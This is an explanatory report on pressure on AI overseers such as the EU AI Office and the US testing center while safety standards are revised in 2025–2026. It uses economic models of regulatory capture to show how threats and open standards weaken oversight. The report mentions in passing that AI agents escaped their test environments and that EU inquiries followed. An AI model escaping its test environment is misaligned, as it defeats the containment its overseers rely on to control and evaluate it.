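# Pressure on AI regulators and overseers while safety standards are being rewritten

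## Who oversees AI developers, and how their standards get rewritten

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited by a Wall Street Journal reporter in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times). A White House spokeswoman responded that the entire administration was working closely together.

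CAISI is one of a fairly small number of overseers of the companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An *overseer* is any body that checks an AI developer against a safety standard. A *standard* is the text an overseer applies: a law, a code of practice, a technical norm, a test protocol or a company's own safety framework. Nearly all of these texts date from the 2020s, and they are still changing. The *revision period* of a standard runs from the announcement that it will change until the new version applies, and CAISI received its instruction in the middle of one. Governments, companies and campaigners all have reasons to push an overseer to be more lenient or more severe. Their influence depends a good deal on who appoints the overseer, who funds it, and what it can do to a developer that breaks the rules.

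### Four kinds of overseer

An enforcing regulator can compel and punish. The main one for general-purpose AI models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against their makers. National authorities deal with most other AI systems. The Commission appoints the Office's staff and pays them from the EU budget, so the Office does not need developers' money, but it does work under a politician, the commissioner Henna Virkkunen. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could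 be fined €600 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) calls recall the toughest measure in the Act.

So far the Office has asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. It also reports that Virkkunen told journalists that requests always come first and that investigations can follow.

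The United States has no federal counterpart. The White House's summary of the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), stresses that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. The New York and California legislatures have passed their own laws on the most advanced models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

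The US government has a testing center that examines AI models, often before their release, and passes on its findings. CAISI (the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and CAISSI since autumn 2026) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a branch of the Commerce Department. The department appoints its head, but the White House can overrule the choice. Congress funds it with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a government loan, which brings the 2026 figure to about $15 million and the ratio to almost six to one. Both comparisons imply a budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million for the British body, the AI Security Institute (AISI).

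Neither center can make a developer do anything. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and no company or federal agency is legally required to heed its results. AISI has no regulatory powers either, although according to Transformer it has more influence within its own government, where it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and shares its findings with regulators. Both centers therefore have to persuade, either through what they publish or through officials who have the powers they lack. This does not always work. CAISI seems to have tested the abilities of one or both of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block them, and its evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision.

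A third-party auditor is an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices. The developer often chooses and pays the auditor, and their contract determines what the auditor may see. The Associated Press points out that large AI companies can limit an evaluator's access or stop using it, so the most an auditor can usually do is publish an unfavourable report, if its contract allows that. Lawmakers can give auditors more power. Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the AI Act requires the maker of a very capable model to have outside experts test it. In the United States, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors and require the leading developers to have one, but developers could still ignore the auditor's recommendations.

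Company safety boards are the overseers closest to the product. The company appoints the members, usually from its own board of directors, and pays them. The boards can call for internal documents, question staff and, if the company's rules allow it, hold back a model, but they cannot fine anyone. Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) promised a similar arrangement in a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) describes an independent committee that would supervise the internal teams running the controls. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House set a date of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and said the companies "will aim to have" a first committee meeting by 31 January 2027, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

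### How a standard changes

The most visible way to rewrite a standard is to amend a law. Legislators publish a text, debate it, vote, and set the date it starts to apply. Until then, the overseer works with the old text or, where the rules are new, has no rules to apply. The European Commission proposed one such package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, in November 2025. It postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, Help Net Security reports. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

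Congress is considering several bills that differ in how much power they would give an overseer. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make National Security Agency (NSA) reviews of powerful models mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do this job in the government's place.

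Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, is changing before a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it to override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. The state laws have been in doubt since December 2025, when Trump signed an order against what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly compliance regime.

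A code of practice or technical norm fills in details that a law leaves open. For example, the AI Act obliges companies to mark AI-generated content, and a separate code describes how they can show that they do so. Over 180 organisations have signed that code. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the marking obligation either way, so whoever drafts the code has a large say in what compliance means even though the law stays the same. Guidelines also shape how a law is applied, and they can arrive after it takes effect. The ban on sexual-image generators took effect on 2 December 2026 with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, but the Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines for applying the ban until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). For at least those five weeks,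 national authorities and the AI Office have to enforce a rule whose official interpretation is still a draft.

In an executive order, a president tells agencies to build a test process by a deadline, and the agencies write the standard without a vote by any legislature. Trump signed such an order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to study a new model before its release. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reported that Trump put off the signing planned for 21 May hours before it was due, saying that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might hurt American companies in their competition with China. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reported that some people in the industry had pressed for a review of only 14 days.

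The signed order provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days and gives developers considerable influence over which models it covers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, called the shorter period a "game changer" because laboratories could take part without delaying their releases (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). The order left the Treasury, the NSA and other agencies to write classified tests of hacking ability that determine whether a model is covered.

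The agencies had until 1 August to finish the wider framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A White House official confirmed that they had finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Reports differ on how much the developers knew. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays Axios, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says that the same three companies and Meta were still waiting to see the details on 4 August, the day of the official briefing. Both can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. The public had seen neither the draft nor the final text by 10 September,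 when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Lastly, a company can revise its own safety framework. Its managers write the new version and choose the date, and they don't need outside approval unless a law or an agreement requires it. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so they are all in a revision period at the same time.

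The main revision periods of 2025 and 2026, with the position as of early December 2026:

| Standard | Route | Revision opened | New version applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Amendment of a law | November 2025 | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| US state AI laws | Executive order, then federal bills | December 2025 | No date; bills pending |
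| US pre-release testing of advanced models | Executive order | June 2026 | Framework finished by 1 August 2026; text unpublished as of 10 September |
| Internal controls at six US companies | Company revision | September 2026 | 31 January 2027 |
| EU guidelines on the ban on sexual-image generators | Guidelines | December 2026 | No date; comments close 8 January 2027 |

### Strictness, pressure and capture

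*Strictness* is how likely an overseer is to find and act on a given breach, and how heavy the consequence is, so it can change while the written rule stays the same. Suppose a breach carries a fine of €15 million and the regulator catches one in ten. The expected fine is then €1.5 million per breach. If the regulator loses half its inspectors and catches only one in twenty, the expected fine falls to €750,000. Doubts about what a law covers have a similar effect. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so specialists doubt that it covers agents that escape during a test. A Commission official says it can, if the escape affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* describes this dispute and reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction.

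*Pressure* is a threat, reward or restriction that changes an overseer's decision without changing the evidence it has. A developer that gets a better rating by hinting that it will stop sharing models with a testing center has applied pressure, whereas one that gets the same rating by sending the center new data on its model has made an argument. Pressure can also work against a developer, as when a politician pushes for a company they dislike to fail its tests, and contradictory demands may just make an overseer's decisions inconsistent.

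*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator persistently serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Pressure can lead to capture, but one lenient decision does not prove it, and neither does agreeing with a company that is right.

### Legitimate direction and improper influence

Elected officials are supposed to direct overseers, within limits. They answer to voters for how strict the rules are, and a government elected on a promise of lighter regulation may lighten it. Four questions help distinguish such direction from improper influence: whether the instruction is public, whether it covers every developer in the same position, whether it comes with reasons, and whether it leaves findings about a particular company alone.

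A hypothetical minister's testing center needs 90 days to examine each model and has a long queue. She publishes an instruction that from the first of next month the center must finish every examination in 45 days and skip minor updates to models it has already tested. She gives the queue as her reason, and examinations already under way continue on the old terms. Critics may well think this reckless, and it probably does make testing less strict. The instruction still passes on all four counts, and critics know that she is responsible for it.

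Suppose the same minister learns, a week before a company releases a model, that the center is about to rate it as dangerous. Her aide calls the head of the center, asks him to lower the rating by one step, and mentions that next year's budget is not settled yet. The aide gives no public instruction and no reason that anyone could examine, and the request concerns a finding about a single company, so it fails every question. It would also fail them all if the minister disliked the company and the aide asked for a worse rating.

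The fourth question needs care because governments have to make decisions about individual companies. A minister with the legal power to block a model may decide whether to do so after reading the center's report, but she may not have the report altered to suit her decision.

Trump's June order was public, came with reasons and was written in general terms, but the framework that grew out of it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it treats all developers alike. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, warned Engadget before the signing that an opaque procedure would let an administration use security as a pretext to block a model for political reasons. The White House says that only developers and researchers who need the criteria will get them. Secrecy makes sense for the details of a hacking test, which could help attackers. It is harder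 to justify for the rest of the framework, since a government can keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides which models to test, how long a review may last and how a developer can contest the result.

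## Why an overseer is easier to influence while its standard is open

Economists have modelled pressure on regulators since the 1970s, mostly with railways, airlines and electricity companies in mind. They offer competing reasons why an official would go easy on a company. The company may have something to give, it may have a way to hurt the official, or the official may want to avoid a public row. They did not study overseers whose standards were changing, so the claim that a revision period makes an overseer easier to influence is an inference from their work.

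### Favours and hidden evidence

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry wants things only a state can provide, such as subsidies, a bar on new competitors, limits on substitute products, or fixed prices. In return, it gives a political party votes and resources such as campaign money. Voters rarely object, because each loses little from any one favour and would need time to find out about it, while the industry gains a lot and follows the issue closely. Stigler wrote that if a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect "a more complaisant successor".

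Some of his evidence came from US states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His test of which occupations obtained licensing laws early was weaker, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant.

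George Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that readers now identify with the idea, Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists five weaknesses of the article, starting with overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of Stigler's theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect big companies, because they can bear the cost of proving a drug safe or following bank rules far more easily than small ones can. An established company may therefore push for stricter rules.

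Stigler wrote mostly about legislators and parties. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) looks at the regulatory agency, which oversees a company for Congress and knows things about it that Congress does not. Suppose an electricity company can supply a town for 80, but Congress thinks the cost may be 100. The agency finds proof of the lower figure. If it reports the proof, Congress allows the company 80. If it keeps quiet, the company receives 100, and would be willing to spend up to the extra 20 on favours for the officials who kept quiet.

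In this kind of model, the agency can withhold proof but cannot forge it, which helps groups that benefit when information stays hidden. A company can ask the agency to stay silent about its true cost, while a consumer group that wants the cost published can only ask the agency to do its job. Laffont and Tirole conclude that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measure inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress. In an earlier abstract of the paper, they reject the view that regulation simply goes to the group willing to pay the most.

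One remedy is for Congress to reimburse most of the company's actual costs. The company then gains little from seeming expensive, so it has little reason to buy the overseer's silence, but it also has little reason to cut its costs. At an AI testing center, that silence would mean withholding a test result from the officials who could act on it.

### Why threats are cheap

A successful threat costs a company little because the company doesn't have to carry it out, whereas a successful bribe has to be paid. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models policymakers who want to be re-elected and who would choose the good policy in every situation if left alone. Once an interest group can harass them, they choose it only in some situations. Honest and able leaders may therefore adopt bad policies or delay reforms.

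*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) added bribes to the model. The title ("silver or lead?") is the question that drug cartels put to Colombian judges, but the threats in the paper also include lawsuits and smear campaigns. An official gives in if the bribe plus the threatened harm is at least as large as the downside of giving in, which includes a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The group pays the bribe only if the official accepts, and carries out the threat only if the official refuses. Some officials have to refuse any offer, for instance because a superior is watching.

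In an invented example, an official loses 10 by giving in, four out of five officials are able to give in, and the group's expense is the square of the bribe or of the threatened harm. With bribes alone, the group must offer 10, at an expense of 100, so it only tries if the favour is worth at least 100. If it can also make threats, its cheapest combination is a bribe of 2 and a threat of 8. Four times out of five it pays the bribe, at an expense of 4, and one time out of five it carries out the threat, at an expense of 64. It spends 16 per attempt on average, or 20 per success, so a favour now only has to be worth 20 for the group to pursue it. The bribe is also a fifth of what it was, so a group that offers only small bribes can still have a lot of influence.

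The same pattern appears in an extreme case from Colombia, where the FARC guerrillas demanded in June 2002 that 463 mayors resign. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. A former guerrilla called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient". People who oversee AI companies are far more likely to face dismissal, a lawsuit or a budget cut than violence, but whoever threatens them also avoids most of the expense of carrying out the threat if they give in.

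Threats also affect who applies for the job. In the example above, an official who gives in receives 2 but loses 10, and one who refuses suffers harm of 8, so both end up 8 worse off. If the salary is worth 100, nobody who could earn more than 92 elsewhere will apply. Bribes alone do not have this effect, because they make up for what the official loses by giving in. The less it costs a group to make threats, the less able the people who take the job. Dal Bó and colleagues find that less able people also take the job when officials control more resources, because more groups then think it worthwhile to pressure them. They acknowledge ignoring an opposite effect, which is that able people may like having room to use their judgement.

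In 2002, banks in Argentina could easily take their regulators to court. Two seats on the central bank's board were vacant, and its president, Mario Blejer, asked for legal immunity partly because he was struggling to recruit. He resigned after Congress refused. In Dal Bo and Di Tella's model, immunity reduces capture where courts are weak and fail to throw out malicious cases, but increases it where courts work well, because there it mostly protects officials who have taken bribes. They recommend deterring people from pressuring officials and making public office more rewarding.

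### Avoiding complaint

An official may also be lenient without being bribed or threatened with anything worse than embarrassment. In 1972 the economist Hilton described regulators who aimed for "minimal squawk", keeping companies quiet in the hope of a later job in the industry. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed that wanting to look competent can be enough to make officials behave this way, even without the hope of such a job.

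In her model, an electricity company's costs have either risen or fallen. The company knows which, but the regulator has only an estimate. If costs have fallen, the regulator should open a rate review, the formal procedure for cutting the company's prices. If they have risen, she should leave prices alone. The company announces that it will go to the press if she orders a price cut when its costs have risen. Otherwise it will stay silent, even if its costs have fallen and she does nothing. Her future employers and professional peers therefore learn about her mistakes only when she has been too tough.

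An able regulator does not mind that a tough decision can reveal her ability, since her estimates are usually right. A less able one knows that a tough decision may expose her, so she sometimes does nothing even when her estimate tells her to act. She does not always do this, because if all less able regulators were always lenient, outsiders would take toughness as proof of ability and she would gain by being tough. Regulators are therefore too lenient overall, even if the company never lies. The bias disappears if outsiders learn about every mistake or about none.

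Leaver tested this against the theory that companies buy regulators, which makes the opposite prediction about how long a regulator's term should be. If companies buy favours, long terms are dangerous because they give both sides time to build trust and collect material for blackmail. But short terms are dangerous if regulators worry about their reputations, because their next job is always close. In Leaver's formula, with a 5% discount rate, reputation counts about 1.4 times as much as the satisfaction of a good decision for a regulator with a ten-year term, and about 2.9 times as much for one with a five-year term. Pennsylvania cut its regulators' terms from ten years to five in 1986.

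In the 2007 working-paper version, Leaver followed 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 US states from 1982 to 1990 and recorded whether each faced a new rate review each year. Companies faced more reviews in states where utility commissioners served longer terms, mainly when the companies' operating costs had been falling, which is when a review is likely to hurt them. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the probability of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the companies whose costs had fallen the most, and there was no change for those whose costs had risen the most. The theory that companies buy regulators predicted fewer reviews under longer terms, but she found no sign of that.

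The yearbooks Leaver used do not consistently record whether the commission or the company asked for a review, so companies may have requested some of the extra reviews under longer terms, usually in order to raise their prices. However, longer terms also went with lower household prices, which suggests that the extra reviews came from the commissions. Commissioners with longer terms might also review more companies because they have more experience. But in eleven states that had shortened their terms, Leaver found that the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points straight away, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. She also notes that the data are compatible with regulators being open to bribes but companies finding it cheaper to complain.

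Her estimate of the benefit to households is probably too high. She puts it at about $20 a year for each extra year of term, assuming that a household uses 105 million BTU of electricity. That is almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours, about three times what a typical American household uses. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours the saving would be just under $7.

### The overseer's choice and the developer's

An inequality can combine these ideas. It is an illustration, does not come from any of the papers above, and uses invented numbers. An overseer that has found a breach acts on it if

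(1 − q)b > pt + r

Here b is the value the overseer puts on acting, for example because it would prevent harm. q is the chance that the revision will make the finding moot, perhaps by dropping the rule. p is the chance that someone will punish the overseer for acting, and t is how much the overseer would lose if punished. r is the reward for leniency, such as continued access to a company's models.

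Let b = 10, p = 0.2, t = 30 and r = 2. While the standard is settled, q = 0 and the overseer acts, because 10 is more than 8. Legislators then announce a revision, and the overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule will disappear. The left side falls to 7, so the overseer no longer acts. The threat is the same as before, but it is enough to stop the overseer once q reaches 0.2. Halving p to 0.1, perhaps by making it harder to dismiss the head of the overseer, would lower the right side to 5, and the overseer would act again.

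Some of this leniency would be sensible even without pressure, because an overseer with few staff may reasonably spend their time on something else if a rule is likely to disappear. Unless the overseer has a better use for its staff, though, it takes both the revision and the pressure to stop it from acting. With no threat and no reward, the right side would be zero and the overseer would still act at q = 0.3.

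The developer does a simpler calculation. It complies with a rule if complying costs less than the expected penalty, which is the chance of a penalty times its size. If complying costs 4, the penalty is 20 and the chance of a penalty is 0.3, the expected penalty is 6 and the developer complies. If it then hears that the rule may be postponed and lowers its estimate of the chance to 0.15, the expected penalty falls to 3 and it stops complying. This can happen on the day of the announcement, when the rule is still in force and the overseer has not dropped any cases.

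The two calculations can reinforce each other. Once developers notice that the overseer no longer acts on a certain kind of breach, they will again lower their estimate of the chance of enforcement, and more of them will stop complying. The overseer then has more breaches to handle with the same number of staff.

### What an open standard adds

Revising a standard makes leniency harder to detect, as well as making findings moot. If a standard requires a 90-day test and a testing center stops after 45 days, anyone who knows both numbers can see that something is wrong. But if one draft requires 90 days and another requires 30, a 45-day test could be a favour to the developer or an honest guess at the final rule. The US executive order of June 2026 changed by that much between an early draft and the signed text.

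The risk of getting caught is part of what an official stands to lose by giving in, so officials are easier to influence when detection is harder. In the bribe-and-threat example, that loss was 10 and the smallest favour worth pursuing was 20. If an unclear text halves the loss to 5, the group needs only a bribe of 1 and a threat of 4, and a favour worth 5 is enough. Many more groups would then find influence worth trying.

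The people who rewrite a standard often decide what powers the overseer will have under it. In *Regulatory Capture*, Hempling (2015), who worked as an adviser and expert witness in utility regulation, describes policymakers who worried that they would lose their powers if they used them. This worry is more realistic during a revision. A legislator who wants to punish an agency normally needs a new bill, but if a bill on the agency's powers is already under discussion, the legislator can add a clause to it. In the inequality, raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to stop the overseer even if its finding is certain to stand (10 against 11). The bill may also offer the agency a new power, which gives it a reason to please whoever can grant that power. For example, the draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors.

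Revising a standard also makes overseers more dependent on companies for information. To write a test for dangerous abilities, officials need to know what the newest models can do, how long a test takes and what it costs, and the developers know this best. A company can hint that its help depends on how the overseer treats it, and a testing center that relies on voluntary agreements would struggle to challenge that threat. The center may also be unable to tell whether a company has exaggerated the cost of a test. In Laffont and Tirole's model, this kind of information gap gives an industry power.

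Finally, a company gains more from a favourable sentence in a standard than from a favour in one case, because the sentence applies to every later case until the next revision. The industries Stigler described put their votes and money into legislation for this reason, and a company with a limited budget for influence would probably do best to spend much of it before the text is final.

A revision does not always weaken an overseer. It can attract campaigners, rival companies and journalists who ignore routine enforcement, and Leaver expects the bias towards leniency to shrink as more informed groups take part. An open consultation would help here, unlike a secret draft. An overseer may also hurry to use a power before it expires, or pursue a case to show legislators what the old rule can catch. In these cases the revision raises the value of acting. If b is 12 instead of 10, the overseer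 in the example acts even at q = 0.3 (8.4 against 8).

### When leniency gets punished

So far the punishment has been for acting. If a minister, a newspaper or a campaign group punishes an overseer for letting companies off, the expected punishment moves to the other side of the inequality, and the overseer acts if

(1 − q)b + pt > r

With the original numbers and q = 0.3, the left side is 13 and the right side is 2, so the overseer acts on a sound finding despite the revision. That may be what the public wants, but the overseer also acts on bad findings. Suppose it privately thinks a complaint against a developer is mistaken, so acting has a value of −3. Under a settled standard (q = 0) and without pressure, it would drop the case. With the pressure, the left side is −3 + 6 = 3, which is still more than 2, so it goes ahead.

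The complaint model also works in reverse. Leaver shows that if an interest group publicises only the mistakes of lenient regulators, less able regulators become too tough. A campaign group, unlike a company, has a reason to do this. *Oust the Louse*, a working paper on US utility commissions, reports that ousting commissioners appears to lower later electricity prices. This would be consistent with replacements learning that commissioners can lose their jobs over high prices.

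While a standard is open, outsiders have no final text to compare decisions with, so excessive severity is as hard to detect as leniency. Threats from both sides may roughly cancel out, but only if they arrive together. If a company's allies press harder in March and campaigners press harder in April, the overseer with q = 0.3 drops a case in March (7 against 8) and pursues an identical one in April (13 against 2). Developers then cannot predict the consequences of a breach, and careful companies have no clear advantage over careless ones.

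### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality does not account well for professional pride. Some of it belongs in b, but an inspector may pursue a finding because it is correct and care very little whether a new text will make it moot, so q hardly matters to them. An overseer is also made up of many people, so a director who wants to drop a case may face opposition from staff who would resign or talk to a journalist.

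The inequality covers a single decision, but overseers and companies deal with each other repeatedly, so reputation also matters. An overseer that gives in to one threat invites more, so it may refuse even when giving in would be better for it in that case. Similarly, a developer that expects a penalty of only 3 may still spend 4 on compliance if its customers would leave after a scandal.

Courts can make an overseer easier or harder to influence. A judge may annul a penalty because the rule was unclear, and an overseer that expects this will see less reason to act. But a judge may also reinstate an official whom a minister dismissed unlawfully, which weakens the threat of dismissal somewhat, or order an agency to enforce a rule that still applies, which makes leniency the riskier choice. How much this matters depends on how quickly the court decides. A ruling that arrives two years after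 a six-month revision comes too late to help the overseer during it, although it may make the next minister more careful.

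## Dismissal, reporting lines and silence: the US testing center

Between June 2025 and November 2026, the US testing center changed its name twice, lost two directors and was ordered to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The administration didn't need a vote in Congress for any of this because, as Transformer points out, no law sets out the center's responsibilities. Some of these steps are on the public record, but others are known only from officials who spoke anonymously.

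### From safety institute to standards center

The center began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, which then took part in published evaluations of American models. UK AISI announced on 18 December 2024 that the British and American institutes had jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 before deployment. It also lists a similar evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center CAISI in June 2025. In the announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The department announced the policy openly, gave a reason and applied it to all developers, as new governments ordinarily do when they redirect an overseer. The center's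 existing agreements with developers also changed to fit Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The center's current mandate awkwardly combines several jobs. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is the industry's main contact in the government and runs voluntary tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and chemical weapons. It also has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Staff who take this last duty seriously have a reason to keep a bad result on an American model quiet, even if nobody asks them to, because a foreign regulator could quote it as grounds for stricter rules.

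### Burns, the deleted notice and the halt

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over as director of the testing center. Four days later, the White House asked him to resign. He left within days, but the reason is less certain. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realizing he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. Some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. No official gives a reason for the resignation request on the record in these accounts.

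A conflict of interest would be a respectable reason, since the center tests Anthropic's models and a director who used to work there might go easy on the company. Governments often deal with this by having the official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment at OpenAI, served as the center's head of AI safety, so a past job at a developer did not generally disqualify someone from working there. But a director has more influence than a head of safety, and the White House may have wanted a stricter rule for the top job. If so, it could have stated the rule and applied it to the next candidate from any company.

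Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns the same month. In May the center announced agreements with three more developers to test models before and after release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* names the developers as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department then removed the notice from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. The removal was publicly visible, but the claim that White House officials ordered it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources. The removal did little to conceal the agreements, which CDO Magazine was still describing on 5 June.

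The same sources told the Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had ordered the center in June to stop publishing model assessments, and that it was still testing models internally. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for security to count for more in model testing, and Trump's executive order was a victory for them. Some officials saw the halt in publication as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. They also complained that the executive order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A public White House national-security memo from the same week offers some support for their view, since its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the center.

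### Gold Eagle, Fall's exit and a line to the White House

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. According to NDTV, the participants included the Commerce and Homeland Security departments but not the center. The omission may mean less than it seems to, because the center is part of the Commerce Department and could contribute through it. But one of the center's main jobs is finding out what AI models can do to software, so the organisers would probably have listed it if they valued its work.

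Fall resigned later that month, after three months as director. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the confirmation of his departure to Monday 20 July, and a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed it to MeriTalk. NDTV reports that the administration gave no reason. There is little evidence that the department hired him only to fill a gap after Burns, which would make the short tenure unremarkable. MeriTalk calls Fall the director and uses "acting director" only for his successor, Arvind Raman. No public evidence connects Fall's exit with the halt or with any test result.

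NIST (2026) announced Raman's confirmation as director of the whole institute on 6 July, when he arrived from Purdue University. Two weeks later he was also running the center. The Commerce Department said at the time that it might name a permanent director for the center within weeks. Sixteen weeks later Raman was still doing both jobs, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November. The same story reports that Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its reports, but it does not name the members who asked.

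By mid-October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order required all agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. So this renaming, unlike the one in 2025, does not seem to reflect a view about the center.

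The change in who directs the center may matter much more. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press does not say whether the force is the office that the center's staff were asked to report to.

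On 24 November the center published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do something beyond what they could already do. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for public comment for 90 days, until 22 February. The center is consulting openly on how to run this one kind of test while the government's wider framework for testing new models remains secret, despite a lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy mentioned in Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

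### What the center still publishes

The November guide is one of several publications that do not fit the claim that the center has stopped publishing its research. The clearest exception is NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 17 July, about five weeks after the Journal reported the halt. The Chinese company Z.ai launched the model on 16 June and the assessment was finished on 8 July, so the center did all of the work after the reported halt.

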